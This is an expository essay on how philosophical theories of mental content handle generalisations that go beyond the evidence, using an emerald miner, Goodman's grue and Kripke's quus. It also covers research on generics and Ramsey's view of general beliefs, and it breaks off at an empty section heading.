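# How theories of mental content treat generalisations that go beyond the evidence

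## Content, evidence and the emerald example

In the philosophy of mind, a theory of mental content explains what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another. For example, it explains why one mental state is a belief about dogs and another is a belief about the weather. General beliefs are a hard case for such theories because they usually cover far more than the thinker has observed.

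A miner has examined 200 emeralds, all from one valley and all green. She now expects any emerald to be green, including one that a dealer tells her is in a sealed box from another continent. Her belief seems to ascribe the colour green to stones on other continents and to stones that nobody will ever dig up, yet none of those stones has ever affected her. Philosophers disagree about what makes it a belief about those stones and about green.

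Gemmologists define emerald partly by its colour. GIA's *Emerald* describes it as the bluish green to green variety of the mineral beryl. For this example, "emerald" must therefore name a kind of stone defined by something other than colour, such as its composition or the way it forms. An emerald that is not green is then at least possible, and the miner could be wrong.

### Content, truth and error

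The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case, and so the condition under which the belief is true. In *Problems of representation II*, Ryder (2009) gives the example of John, who thinks that the sun is bright. The content of John's belief is that the sun is bright, and his hope that the sun is bright has the same content, as do the English sentence and its French translation. Ryder grants that "content" is a term of art and that philosophers can dispute how much it covers. They might disagree, for example, about whether a sighted person, a blind person and a dog could all share the belief that a certain stop sign is red. But he reports that the standard view among naturalists is that truth conditions are at least part of content. Truth conditions are enough to raise every difficulty about the emeralds.

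Whether a belief is true depends on its content and on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, which might change its truth value if it were instead a belief that today is hot, with no change in the weather. Similarly, if the emeralds of some distant country were blue, the miner's belief would be false if its content were that all emeralds are green, but true if it were only that the emeralds of her valley are green.

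A theory of content must therefore also explain error. A state counts as a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others, so it must be possible for the state to be false. Simple theories often rule this out. On the crudest causal theory, a mental state represents cats if and only if cats are its only cause. If a small fox causes Joan to think there is a cat in front of her, cats are not the only cause of her state, so the theory implies that it does not represent cats. It must instead represent something like "a cat or a small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor.

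Theorists can make the same move with general beliefs. If someone shows the miner a blue emerald from abroad, a theorist can reply that her belief was only ever about the valley's emeralds. If that reply were always available, nobody could hold a false generalisation. A theory of content must therefore give grounds for rejecting the reply when the thinker did believe the wider claim.

Many philosophers who work on content also want the explanation to be naturalistic. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) defines naturalistic theories as those that account for content in non-intentional and non-semantic terms, that is, without using aboutness or meaning. Paul Grice's theory of meaning is not naturalistic in this sense. He held, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to have an effect on an audience through the audience's recognition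 of that intention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, this was not an attempt to naturalise meaning, because intentions have contents of their own and Grice left those unexplained.

*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) sets a stricter standard. The theorist must connect content, in an explanatory way, with non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative properties. The theory must also at least be compatible with content supervening on the physical, which means that any difference in content requires a physical difference. Shea does not ask for a definition of content in the vocabulary of physics, since many sciences count as naturalistic even though they deal in properties that nobody can reduce to physics.

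This standard is harder to meet than it looks. A theorist might propose that a state represents whatever it reliably signals when conditions for observation are good. But Ryder points out that recognising a tuba may take good light, while recognising a star takes darkness. So to list the good conditions for a given state, the theorist must already know whether it is about tubas or stars, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

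Three families of theory are relevant to the miner. Causal theories hold that a state's content depends on what causes it or reliably occurs with it, so a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. Functional theories hold that content depends on what a state does. This can mean its use in inference and action, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, or the biological function of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Interpretationist theories hold that a state has whatever content the best overall interpretation of the thinker would ascribe to it. *Mental Content* (Schulte, 2023) also covers structuralist theories and theories based on conscious experience.

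### The epistemic problem and the constitutive problem

The epistemic problem is whether the miner is justified in her belief. Her 200 stones all come from one place, and a critic could say that some peculiarity of the local rock may colour them, which would make them poor evidence about emeralds anywhere else. The constitutive problem is what makes her belief the belief it is. The critic's complaint does not bear on this problem, because a person who generalises badly has still generalised, and the critic who calls the miner rash has already taken her to believe something about emeralds outside the valley.

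Content is prior to justification, because justification relates a body of evidence to a content. The same 200 stones strongly support the claim that the next emerald from the valley will be green, give weaker support to the claim that emeralds on every continent are green, and give no support to the claim that emeralds are blue. So nobody can say whether the miner's belief is justified without some view of which claim she believes. Content is prior in explanation rather than in time, since she never has a belief without a content.

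Reversing the order, so that the miner believes whatever her evidence justifies her in believing, would make unjustified belief impossible. If a tourist saw a single emerald and concluded that all emeralds are green, on the reversed account he would turn out to believe something more modest, which one stone does justify, just as Joan turned out to believe in a cat or a small fox. The proposal also breaks Shea's rule against normative terms, since what a thinker's evidence justifies is a matter of what she ought to believe. On a more careful version, an interpreter makes the thinker come out reasonable on the whole while allowing for lapses. This version avoids the objection about the tourist, but whether it is naturalistic depends on how its defender explains "reasonable".

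Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known attempt to pose the constitutive problem by itself. Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what fact about a speaker made it true that she meant one thing by a word in the past and not another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic does not question the speaker's memory, and he allows her access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might settle what she meant. A sceptic about knowledge would never concede that much, because he doubts whether our actual capacities are adequate, whereas Kripke's sceptic doubts whether there is any such fact to know. Most commentators read Kripke this way, but Hannah Ginsborg has defended an epistemological reading.

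The two problems are easy to confuse because the 200 stones figure in both. The stones are the miner's evidence, and they are also part of the causal history that, on many theories, helps give her thoughts of emeralds and of green their content. Theorists who cite the stones should say which of these roles they mean.

### The scope question and the property question

The constitutive problem has two parts. The scope question is which objects the miner's belief covers. It might cover every emerald, only those in the valley, or only those she will come across in her working life. The property question is which property she ascribes to those objects. Green is the obvious candidate, but her 200 stones have many other properties in common. The standard rival is Nelson Goodman's grue. A thing examined before some time *t* is grue if and only if it is green, and anything else is grue if and only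 if it is blue.

Let *t* be a future date, and suppose that some emeralds, including some in the valley, will still be unexamined at *t*. Here are three ways the world might be.

- Every emerald is green.
- The valley's emeralds are green and all others are blue, and jewellers abroad have already examined some of the blue ones.
- Every emerald that anyone examines before *t* is green, and every other emerald is blue, including the unexamined ones in the valley.

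In all three cases the miner's 200 stones are green, so her evidence is the same. But whether her belief is true depends on which content it has.

| Possible content of the belief | Every emerald is green | Only the valley's emeralds are green | Only emeralds examined before *t* are green |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | true | false | false |
| The valley's emeralds are green | true | true | false |
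| All emeralds are grue | false | false | true |
| The emeralds examined before *t* are green | true | false | true |

No two rows match, so these are four different contents. ("All" is a simplification, since an everyday generalisation can survive a few odd stones.)

Most people would put the miner in the first row without hesitation. Ryder thinks we should take that verdict seriously because a theory of content should not imply that we are usually radically mistaken about the contents of our own or other people's minds. If a philosopher proposed that every mental state has the content that Bozo is a clown, and could not convincingly explain why we were so badly wrong, we would rightly say that the proposal was false or was about something other than mental content. A theory that implies ordinary thinkers believe emeralds are grue is open to the same suspicion.

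Some philosophers prefer to test a theory differently, by comparing the contents it assigns with those ascribed in our best scientific explanations. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* objects to two common ways of making this comparison. Even without those objections, the comparison would probably settle little about the miner. A psychologist who writes that the miner "believes that emeralds are green" is using an everyday sentence, and the dispute is about what makes that sentence the right one to use.

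The fourth content in the table follows from two of the others. If all emeralds are green, then those examined before *t* are green. If all emeralds are grue, then those examined before *t* are also green, because a thing examined before *t* is grue only if it is green. The two generalisations differ about all the remaining emeralds, which are green on the first and blue on the second.

Suppose a theory of content yields only the shared consequence that, given the miner's history and behaviour, her belief is true only if the emeralds examined before *t* are green. The scope question is still open, because nothing follows about whether the belief covers any other emerald. The property question is also open, though this is less obvious because the word "green" appears in the result. Among things examined before *t*, the green ones are exactly the grue ones, so the theorist could have stated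 the same condition by writing "the emeralds examined before *t* are grue". The word "green" comes from the theorist's own habits of description, not from the theory.

She also cannot reply that the miner's belief at least entails the condition she has found, because beliefs entail a great deal that is not their content. Ryder makes a similar point about perception. A signal that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present, but someone can recognise a tuba without knowing what a brass instrument is.

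The two questions are also harder to separate than their names suggest. A thing is "valley-green" if it is either green or located outside the valley. "All emeralds are valley-green" is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as "the valley's emeralds are green". So a theorist who shows that the miner's belief covers every emerald has not yet shown that the belief is that all emeralds are green. She must also exclude properties like valley-green, which every stone outside the valley has whatever its colour.

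If the miner believed that all emeralds were valley-green, she would only be leaving open the colour of distant stones, whereas if she believed that all emeralds were grue, she would be committed to any emerald not examined before *t* being blue. If there were even one such emerald, this belief and the belief that all emeralds are green could not both be true.

Correlations in the miner's experience will not rule out grue or valley-green. Shea observes that any state that carries correlational information about natural properties also carries it about less natural rivals, including disjunctive ones. Each of the 200 stones was green when she looked at it, and also grue and valley-green.

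## What a defeasible generalisation might say

Suppose a colleague hands the miner an emerald that lost its colour in a workshop fire. She will probably say that fire ruins emeralds and still expect the next one to be green. If she believes that every emerald without exception is green, this stone makes her belief false. But she sees no conflict, and most people would agree with her.

Her belief is a defeasible generalisation. It guides her expectations about new cases but allows for exceptions, and she would withdraw it if she got the right evidence. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what a person with such a belief takes to be the case, and on one view she does not take anything to be the case.

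### Five candidates

When the miner thinks that emeralds are green, she might have any of the following in mind.

- A strict universal: every emerald, at any place and time, is green.
- A valley universal: every emerald in the valley is green.
- A statistical claim: most emeralds are green.
- A generic claim: normal emeralds are green.
- A rule: on meeting an emerald, expect it to be green.

Three possible worlds help to compare them. In the first, every emerald is green. In the second, damage has discoloured 2 per cent of emeralds, including a few in the valley, and the rest are green. In the third, the valley's emeralds, a small share of the world's total, are green and all others are blue. The miner's 200 green stones fit all three worlds, although in the second she has been lucky. If she had picked her stones at random in that world, the chance of finding no discoloured one among 200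 would be a little under 2 per cent.

| Candidate | Every emerald is green | Damage has discoloured 2 per cent | Valley emeralds are green, all others blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict universal | true | false | false |
| Valley universal | true | false | true |
| Statistical claim | true | true | false |
| Generic claim | true | true | false |

The statistical claim and the generic claim get the same values here, but they are different contents. Suppose that careless heating has discoloured 60 per cent of the world's emeralds. Then most emeralds are not green, but normal ones may still be. The statistical claim can also be true when the generic claim is false. Sarah-Jane Leslie and her collaborators found that adults reject the sentence "Canadians are right-handed", although they know that most Canadians are.

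The rule has no row because it cannot be true or false. "Keep left", for example, is bad advice in France, but it is not false there. The particular expectations that the miner forms by following her rule can be true or false. If every emerald is green, all these expectations will be true. If damage has discoloured 2 per cent, about 98 in 100 will be true, provided she meets a fair sample. If only the valley's emeralds are green, her expectations will be true inside the valley and false outside it. How often she is right therefore depends on where she goes, but the truth value of the strict universal does not.

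A thinker can also combine these candidates. She might believe that most of the valley's emeralds are green, or that normal emeralds are grue. So how far a belief allows exceptions is separate from which stones it covers and which property it ascribes to them.

### Generics and normality

Linguists call "Emeralds are green" a generic sentence, because it generalises about a kind without using a word such as "all" or "most". Generics vary in how many exceptions they allow. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (2019) gives four examples. "Ants are insects" allows no exceptions, "Tigers have stripes" allows a few abnormal tigers, "Ducks lay eggs" allows about half of all ducks, and "Sharks attack people" allows perhaps 99 per cent of sharks. In an earlier experiment the paper reviews, adults accepted sentences of these four types 90, 96, 85 and 77 per cent of the time, respectively. "Emeralds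 are green" looks most like the sentence about tigers.

One explanation of this pattern is that a generic contains an unpronounced operator that works like "all" but covers only normal members of the kind. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) attributes an analysis of this type to Pelletier and Asher. It suits the miner, since a burnt emerald is not normal and so does not count against her. But it has trouble with "Birds lay eggs", because male birds are normal and do not lay eggs. Pelletier and Asher therefore require only that the normal members of some relevant subset, here mature females, have the property.

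That repair raises the scope question again. If an analyst may restrict a generic to a relevant subset, he might choose the valley's emeralds, and then "Emeralds are green" would be true even if all the others were blue. He can probably resist this choice, because egg-laying is part of reproduction and so makes the females relevant, whereas nothing about being green makes the valley relevant. But he needs some such reason, and "relevant" cannot just mean whichever subset makes the sentence true.

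He also has to explain what makes an emerald normal. If normal emeralds are the common sort, the generic claim is hard to tell apart from the statistical one. On another proposal, a feature is normal for a kind when things have it because they belong to that kind. If the composition that makes a stone an emerald also makes it green, then green is normal for emeralds even if fires have discoloured most of them. The miner's belief then has a truth condition that does not depend on how many emeralds are green.

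In work published in 2008, Leslie set aside the traditional question of how words relate to the world and asked the psychological question of how people understand generics. She argued that people have an inborn way of generalising, which is not very systematic, and that they use generics to express the results. For instance, people generalise from very few cases when a property is dangerous, because someone who sees a shark attack a swimmer and draws no general conclusion may be attacked too. Leslie also distinguishes exceptions that merely lack a property from exceptions that have a striking alternative to it. A male duck does not lay eggs, but it does not produce young in some other way either, so it does little to weaken people's acceptance of "Ducks lay eggs". A hardback is a definite alternative to a paperback, which helps to explain why people reject "Books are paperbacks" even though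 they know that most books are.

The distinction applies to the emeralds because the burnt stone has lost its colour, while a blue emerald from abroad has a different colour. Leslie's account therefore predicts that people will overlook the burnt stone but treat the blue one as a counterexample. However, this is a prediction about what people will accept. The kind of mechanism she describes could explain why the miner generalised from 200 stones and why the fire did not bother her, but it would not settle how the world must be for the miner's belief to be true.

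### How little people need and how much they infer

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, ran four experiments on the relation between the evidence for a generic and what people conclude from it. They used invented kinds of animal so participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one task they told participants what percentage of a kind had some feature and asked whether the generic was true. In another they presented a generic as fact, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and asked what percentage of lorches had them.

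Participants who started from the sentence took it to cover nearly all lorches, but those who started from the percentages judged it true over a wide range, sometimes when only 10 or 30 per cent of lorches had the feathers. Psychologists generally regard this gap as peculiar to generics and do not expect it with an explicit quantifier such as "most". The gap matters outside the laboratory because one person can accept a generic on weak grounds and pass it on to another, who then takes it to hold almost without exception. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, mention stereotypes as a possible result, but add that little was known about whether the gap also appears with social groups.

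The gap is also a problem for a theory of content. A theorist who looks at when people accept a generalisation will rely on the low figures and conclude that the miner believes something weak, perhaps that a fair number of emeralds are green. A theorist who looks at what people go on to infer will rely on the high figures and conclude that she has a belief about nearly all emeralds. To agree on a single content, they must say that people either accept generics too easily or infer too much from them, and the experiments do not show which.

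The pattern also may not carry over to the miner. Participants judged sentences about imaginary animals, whereas she formed her belief by handling real stones, all of which were green. If she had found 20 green stones and 180 blue ones, she might well reject "Emeralds are green".

In the same experiments, participants accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than similar ones about ordinary properties, much as Leslie's account predicts. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed an effect of danger in three preregistered experiments but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size. Even a large effect would be awkward to build into the content of a belief. The danger sharks pose is a good reason to form a belief about them on thin evidence, but it does not follow that little is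 required for the belief to be true.

A similar caution applies to much of the debate about what makes people accept generics. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) compares pragmatic theories, on which people find a generic justifiable if it expresses useful knowledge, with statistical theories, on which the distribution of the feature has to meet certain criteria. Both kinds of theory are about when people think someone is entitled to a generalisation, which is closer to the epistemic problem than to the constitutive one.

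### Ramsey's variable hypotheticals

The idea that a general belief is a rule comes from Frank Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929, which discusses unrestricted generalisations such as "All men are mortal". Ramsey had earlier held that such a sentence is a very long conjunction, so that "Everything is green" amounts to "*a* is green and *b* is green" and so on for every object. He had given up this view by 1929. Richard Braithwaite, who edited Ramsey's *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931), reports that in 1929 Ramsey came to reject the existence of any actual infinite collection, which would rule out a conjunction with infinitely many parts.

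Holton and Price (2003), in *Ramsey on Saying and Whistling*, find several considerations behind the change, and Rushing (2023), in *Decision and Theories in Ramsey's Philosophy*, sets them out. Nobody can write down an infinite conjunction or even take one in. Nobody uses the whole of one either, and on Ramsey's view understanding a proposition is a matter of using it. Finally, someone who is confident of a generalisation is really confident about some particular case. On this account, the miner's confidence that emeralds are green is only her confidence, whenever a particular emerald is in question, that it is green.

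Ramsey concluded that if a generalisation is not a conjunction, it is not a proposition. He called it a "variable hypothetical", and took it to be a rule for judging: "If I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G". He thought that beliefs about particular things, by contrast, are like maps that people steer by, and he tied their truth to the success of the actions based on them. Someone who accepts that all emeralds are green has acquired a habit of adding to the map. Whenever she comes to believe that something is an emerald, she also comes to believe that it is green.

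This suits defeasible generalisations in some ways. The miner can make an exception for the burnt stone without having believed anything false, and she need not have any opinion about stones that nobody will ever find. Having different habits is not itself a disagreement, but it can lead to one. Teichmann (2014), in *Ryle on hypotheticals*, points out that if one person's rule is to regard Fs as Gs and another's is to regard them as non-Gs, they will form opposite beliefs about the next F they meet, and one of them will turn out to be right. Teichmann also suggests a more objective wording, on which one *should* regard an F as a G. The two people could then disagree before any F turns up, but a naturalistic theory could not take this "should" for granted.

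Holton and Price argue that Ramsey's position is unstable, because his reasons for denying that generalisations are propositions apply to everything else as well. They say the argument requires only that the true instances of a generalisation go far beyond those that any speaker will ever meet. This can happen in a finite domain if it is large enough, so the argument does not depend on infinity. Rushing gives the example of the grains of sand on Laguna Beach, which are finite in number, although nobody will weigh more than a few of them. The same is presumably true of emeralds.

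Ordinary predicates go beyond acquaintance in the same way. Understanding "green" partly involves being ready to apply it to new things, and no list of the green things a speaker has already met determines which new things it is true of. So if going beyond acquaintance disqualifies "Emeralds are green" from being a proposition, it also disqualifies "The stone in the box is green". Holton and Price connect this point with Ludwig Wittgenstein's later discussion of following a rule.

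They add that Ramsey cannot save the distinction by saying that only general beliefs are dispositions to form other beliefs. Someone who believes that Martha is dangerous is disposed to believe, when she sees Martha approach, that a dangerous person is approaching. Even grasping a concept is a disposition to apply it in certain circumstances. Ramsey compares a belief to a map we steer by, but a person can steer by a map only if she has already learned its key.

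Cheryl Misak replied in 2016 that Ramsey would have accepted all this. On her reading, he came to think that every belief outside logic and mathematics is a habit with which we meet the future, and that we should assess all such beliefs by how well they serve us. General beliefs would then aim at truth as much as any others, so there would be no distinction left to defend. Rushing thinks the textual evidence for this reading is weak, because it rests on a few isolated quotations and on views that Ramsey held in 1927. *Ramsey's Ubiquitous Pragmatism* addresses both whether Ramsey took his account to apply to all judgements and whether he should have. Only the second question matters for the miner's case, and Misak's reply does not make that case any easier. If the belief that a particular stone is green is also a habit that goes beyond its past instances, a theorist who replaces the miner's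 general belief with a rule still has to explain what "green" contributes to that rule.

### Exceptions and refutations

An exception to a generalisation does not fit it but leaves it true, while a refutation makes it false. The candidates differ on which cases are exceptions and which are refutations. Suppose that, after seeing the burnt stone, the miner opens a shipment of undamaged blue emeralds from abroad.

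If the content of her belief is the strict universal, it allows no exceptions, and the burnt stone had already shown it to be false. A theorist who prefers this candidate must explain how her mental state comes to be about every emerald, and why she kept the belief after the fire. He might say that she tolerates exceptions in her attitude to the content, although the content itself allows none. She would then go on relying on a strictly false belief because it is close enough to the truth, as people do when they treat the earth as a sphere.

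If the miner's belief is a universal generalisation about the valley alone, the shipment is irrelevant to it, and so is neither an exception nor a refutation. The theorist must then find something that limits her belief to the valley. In conversation, the setting often limits what a speaker means, as when a host says that everyone has arrived and means everyone he invited. But the miner expected the dealer's sealed box from another continent to contain a green stone. If her belief was only about the valley, that expectation must have come from somewhere else.

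If she holds the statistical claim, only the number of stones matters. A small shipment of blue emeralds would count as exceptions, but a large enough supply would refute her, as would enough fires. Something in her state must then represent a proportion, and it must be possible to say what distinguishes "most" from "nearly all" in her thinking. Some psychologists hold that people generalise generically by default and that quantified thoughts take more effort. If they are right, we credit the miner with a more complicated thought than she needed when we attribute the statistical claim to her.

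If the belief is a generic claim, the explanation of each case decides whether it counts as an exception. The burnt stone is an exception because fire accounts for its colour, but even a modest number of undamaged blue emeralds seriously threatens the claim, since they may be normal. This is closest to how most people would expect the miner to react. But the theorist cannot let "normal" mean whatever the miner is prepared to treat as normal. Otherwise she could dismiss every blue emerald as abnormal and her belief could never be false, which is the same problem that arose for Joan and the small fox. There must be a fact about which emeralds are normal that she could get wrong, and something must connect her mental state with that fact.

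On the rule view, the blue stones don't refute the miner, because a rule can't be false. They go against her expectations, and after enough of them she may drop or change the rule. The theorist must explain what gives content to the belief that triggers the rule (that this is an emerald) and to the belief it produces (that this is green), and what makes it a rule of expecting green emeralds rather than grue ones. He must also account for how people reason with generalisations. If the miner thinks that the dealer must be lying if emeralds are green, she is using "emeralds are green" as a supposition, just as she might use "it is raining". She isn't following the rule or telling anyone else to follow it, and it is hard to see how a rule could serve as a supposition.

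## Grue and quus: why past cases leave content open

A theory of content must explain why the miner's state concerns green and not grue, whether she has a strict universal belief, a generic one or only a rule for forming expectations. Nelson Goodman introduced "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked why the evidence of 200 green emeralds supports one prediction about other emeralds and not a rival one. Almost thirty years later, Saul Kripke used the same kind of example to ask what a speaker means.

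### What "grue" means

A thing examined before *t* is grue if and only if it is green, and anything else is grue if and only if it is blue. Goodman's partner term, "bleen", swaps the two colours. Let *t* be the start of 2100. A green emerald that a miner examined last week is grue. A blue emerald that stays in the ground until 2101 is also grue, and it is grue already, because nobody will examine it before *t*.

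On Goodman's definition, an emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald examined last week and found to be green will still be green in 2101, and it will still be grue because it was examined before 2100. Writers often say instead that a grue thing is green until *t* and blue afterwards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it this way in passing. Goodman later complained about this misreading, although he accepted that a version about the temporal stages of objects raises basically the same riddle.

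The mistake of thinking that grue emeralds must turn blue makes the hypothesis look easier to dismiss than it is. "All emeralds are grue" is compatible with every emerald keeping its colour for ever, so the miner can't refute it by replying that emeralds don't change colour. It requires a strange coincidence, in which every emerald that people examine before 2100 is green and every other emerald is blue.

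Each of the miner's 200 green stones is also grue, so each is a positive instance of both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". Opening the dealer's sealed box tomorrow would not help her choose between them, because she would be examining the stone before *t*, and on either hypothesis it will then be green. The hypotheses differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before *t*. If people dig up new emeralds in 2101 and find them green, they will refute this grue hypothesis, but anyone can then propose another with a later date.

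Olson's *Similarity, Properties and Concepts* mentions "gred" and "grsoft", which replace the blue in "grue" with red or soft. With enough such predicates, the same 200 stones could support almost any prediction about the rest. Olson uses this to distinguish Goodman's riddle from David Hume's older problem of induction. Hume's sceptic doubts that the future will be uniform with the past, whereas Goodman's sceptic asks what would count as uniform. For example, if the pattern so far were that emeralds are grue, a blue emerald first examined in 2101 would continue it.

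### Counting the possibilities

Suppose that there are 210 emeralds in the world, each either green or blue. The miner has examined 200 of them, and nobody will examine the other 10 before *t*. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign colours to those 10, all consistent with everything she has observed. One assignment makes them all green, and another makes them all blue, as the grue hypothesis implies. The remaining 1,022 are mixtures, and for each of these a philosopher could invent a predicate that is true of all 210 stones.

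If the miner treated every assignment as equally likely, she could never learn anything about the next stone. Any unexamined stone is green in 512 of the 1,024 assignments and blue in the other 512, so its chance of being green is still one half, as it was before she had looked at any emeralds. To learn from experience, she has to give some assignments more weight than others.

Laplace's rule of succession is a well-known way to do this. It treats each possible number of green emeralds, from 0 to 210, as equally likely, and then treats every way of distributing that number among the stones as equally likely. After 200 green stones, the chance that a given remaining stone is green is 201/202, or about 99.5 per cent. The rule gives a conflicting result when applied to the number of *grue* emeralds. All 200 examined stones were grue, so the chance that a given remaining stone is grue is also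 201/202, but a remaining stone is grue only if it is blue. The two calculations use the same formula and the same evidence, and differ only in the predicate.

### The symmetry argument

An obvious objection is that "grue" is a made-up compound whose definition mentions a time, whereas "green" simply names a colour. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a speaker starts with.

| Colour of the thing | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
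|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

If we start with "green" and "blue", we need to mention *t* to define "grue". But people who learned "grue" and "bleen" first could define a green thing as one that is either examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen. For them, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. So a critic who rejects "grue" because of the form of its definition is relying only on which words he learned first.

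Richard Swinburne looked for an asymmetry in how people apply the words. Someone who has lost track of the date can still tell that a stone in front of her is green. To tell whether it is grue, she also has to know whether she or anyone else is examining it before *t*. This difference remains even though the definitions are symmetrical. But it seems to be a difference in what people can recognise, and Goodman's sceptic will ask why that should be a guide to stones that nobody has examined.

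The symmetry is also hard to maintain once there is more to describe than the colours of emeralds. Green stones reflect light of certain wavelengths because of their chemical composition. A speaker who takes grue as basic must explain why grue stones examined before *t* reflect one range of wavelengths and other grue stones reflect another. To avoid this, he must also replace "wavelength" with a grue-like term, then the terms of chemistry, and so on. That makes the sceptic's position much less attractive, but not contradictory. Some philosophers conclude that green is a more natural property than grue, whatever words people use.

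Goodman's own, more modest solution was to ask how often people had projected each predicate, that is, used it to extend a generalisation from examined cases to others. People have often projected "green" and almost never "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about the remaining cases, he recommended rejecting the one with the much less entrenched predicate. The miner should therefore expect the remaining stones to be green.

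Olson objects that this makes the answer depend on an accident of history. If we met someone whose culture had long projected "grue", we would have no good argument that our predictions were warranted and his were not. Goodman could perhaps accept that. He thought that rules of inference, including deductive ones, are justified by fitting the inferences people are prepared to accept, so he did not expect a standard outside all practice. But then entrenchment explains only which hypothesis our own practice favours.

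To count past projections of green, Goodman must also assume that people meant green when they said "green". Nearly everything anyone has called "green" was something they had examined, and so was also grue. If speakers had meant grue all along, the same record would make grue the well-entrenched property.

### Kripke's quus

Kripke's version uses arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it out as follows. Someone has so far added only numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers "125", and a "bizarre" sceptic asks how she can be sure that she used to mean plus by "+" and not quus, where:

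- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

The limit applies to the inputs, so 30 quus 40 is still 70, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Even if she had correctly added all 3,249 (57 × 57) ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, every answer would also have been correct for quus. The sceptic concludes that if she wants to go on using "+" as she did before, she may have to answer "5" to "68 + 57".

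The argument can be set out in steps.

1. If she meant plus by "+", some fact about her made it so, and that fact excludes her having meant quus.
2. She has faultless access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind that might do this. If there is such a fact, she can cite it.
3. The fact must settle the correct answer to every sum, including those she has never considered, and it must show why "125" is not an arbitrary answer.
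4. Her past answers do not settle this, because they fit both functions.
5. No rule that she gave herself settles it, because the words of the rule raise the same question.
6. Nothing else about her settles it either.
7. So there was no fact that she meant plus.
8. Nothing in this reasoning depends on the past or on the sign "+", so there is no fact about what anyone means by anything.

In step 5, for example, suppose she told herself to count out one heap of marbles, then another, and then count the two together. The sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the ordinary result when both heaps have fewer than 57 marbles and 5 otherwise. Kripke considers many candidates in step 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her dispositions, the workings of a machine that she resembles, the simplicity of the addition hypothesis, a special experience of meaning plus,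 a mental image, a basic mental state that nothing further explains, and her grasp of an abstract object. Kripke calls the final conclusion "insane and intolerable", then develops a way to preserve ordinary talk about meaning without the kind of facts the sceptic asked for.

People usually present the puzzle as one about new cases. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, objects that this leaves out an important detail, since the sceptic can also question someone's answer to a sum they have done before. If they answered 4 to 2 + 2 yesterday, that fits a rule on which the answer is 4 up to yesterday and 5 from today. So the sceptic could still question their answers even if they had already done every sum.

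Although Kripke writes about words, his argument applies equally to thoughts. It relies only on the fact that a content fits some cases and not others, which, as Paul Boghossian pointed out, is as true of beliefs as of sentences. The miner's concept of green has fitted every stone she has applied it to, but a concept of grue would have fitted them too. Kripke argues that having a certain colour in mind would not show which of the two she meant, because any green sample she pictured was also grue. According to the abstract of *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language*, it is strange that Kripke calls the problem radically original while also comparing it to Goodman's.

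### Dispositions and their limits

In his 1989 survey, *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian treats it as beyond dispute that past use and conscious experience do not fix meaning. He regards Kripke's rejection of dispositions as the more important and more controversial step.

Dispositions are a promising candidate because they go beyond anything that has happened. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the speaker may never have met the sum 68 + 57, but she could still have been disposed last year to answer "125", which is enough to rule out quus as defined above. The miner's dispositions would also rule out grue, because she would refuse to call a blue emerald green if someone showed her one fresh from the ground in 2101. No list of the stones she has already seen could have excluded grue.

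The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to dispositional theories: that dispositions are finite, that people can be disposed to make systematic errors, and that meaning is normative.

Plus has a value for every pair of numbers, however large, but a person's dispositions are finite. Someone who reads one digit a second for 80 years gets through about 2.5 billion digits. If a number is longer than that, she will die before she finishes reading it, so she has no disposition to answer a question about it. Kripke's sceptic then redefines quus so that it agrees with plus wherever she has a disposition to add, and equals 5 everywhere else. The miner's sceptic can likewise replace grue, which her dispositions exclude, with a property they do not exclude, one that belongs to green things she could be shown and to blue things she could not.

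Systematic error is a problem for the simple dispositional theory because people are disposed to make mistakes. A child who regularly forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he has correctly computed a function other than addition. Similarly, if the miner is disposed to call certain blue stones green by lamplight, the theory implies that her concept is true of those stones by lamplight, so she is right about them. The crudest causal theory had the same problem with Joan, who took a small fox for a cat.

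According to the normativity objection, dispositions concern what a speaker will say, while meaning concerns what she ought to say. The strength of this objection depends on what "ought" means. Nearly everyone agrees that if she means plus, "125" is correct and "5" is incorrect, but many philosophers deny that she is therefore obliged to say "125". A dispositional theorist can deny this too, but must still explain what makes "125" correct, which brings back the problem of error.

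### Idealised and standard conditions

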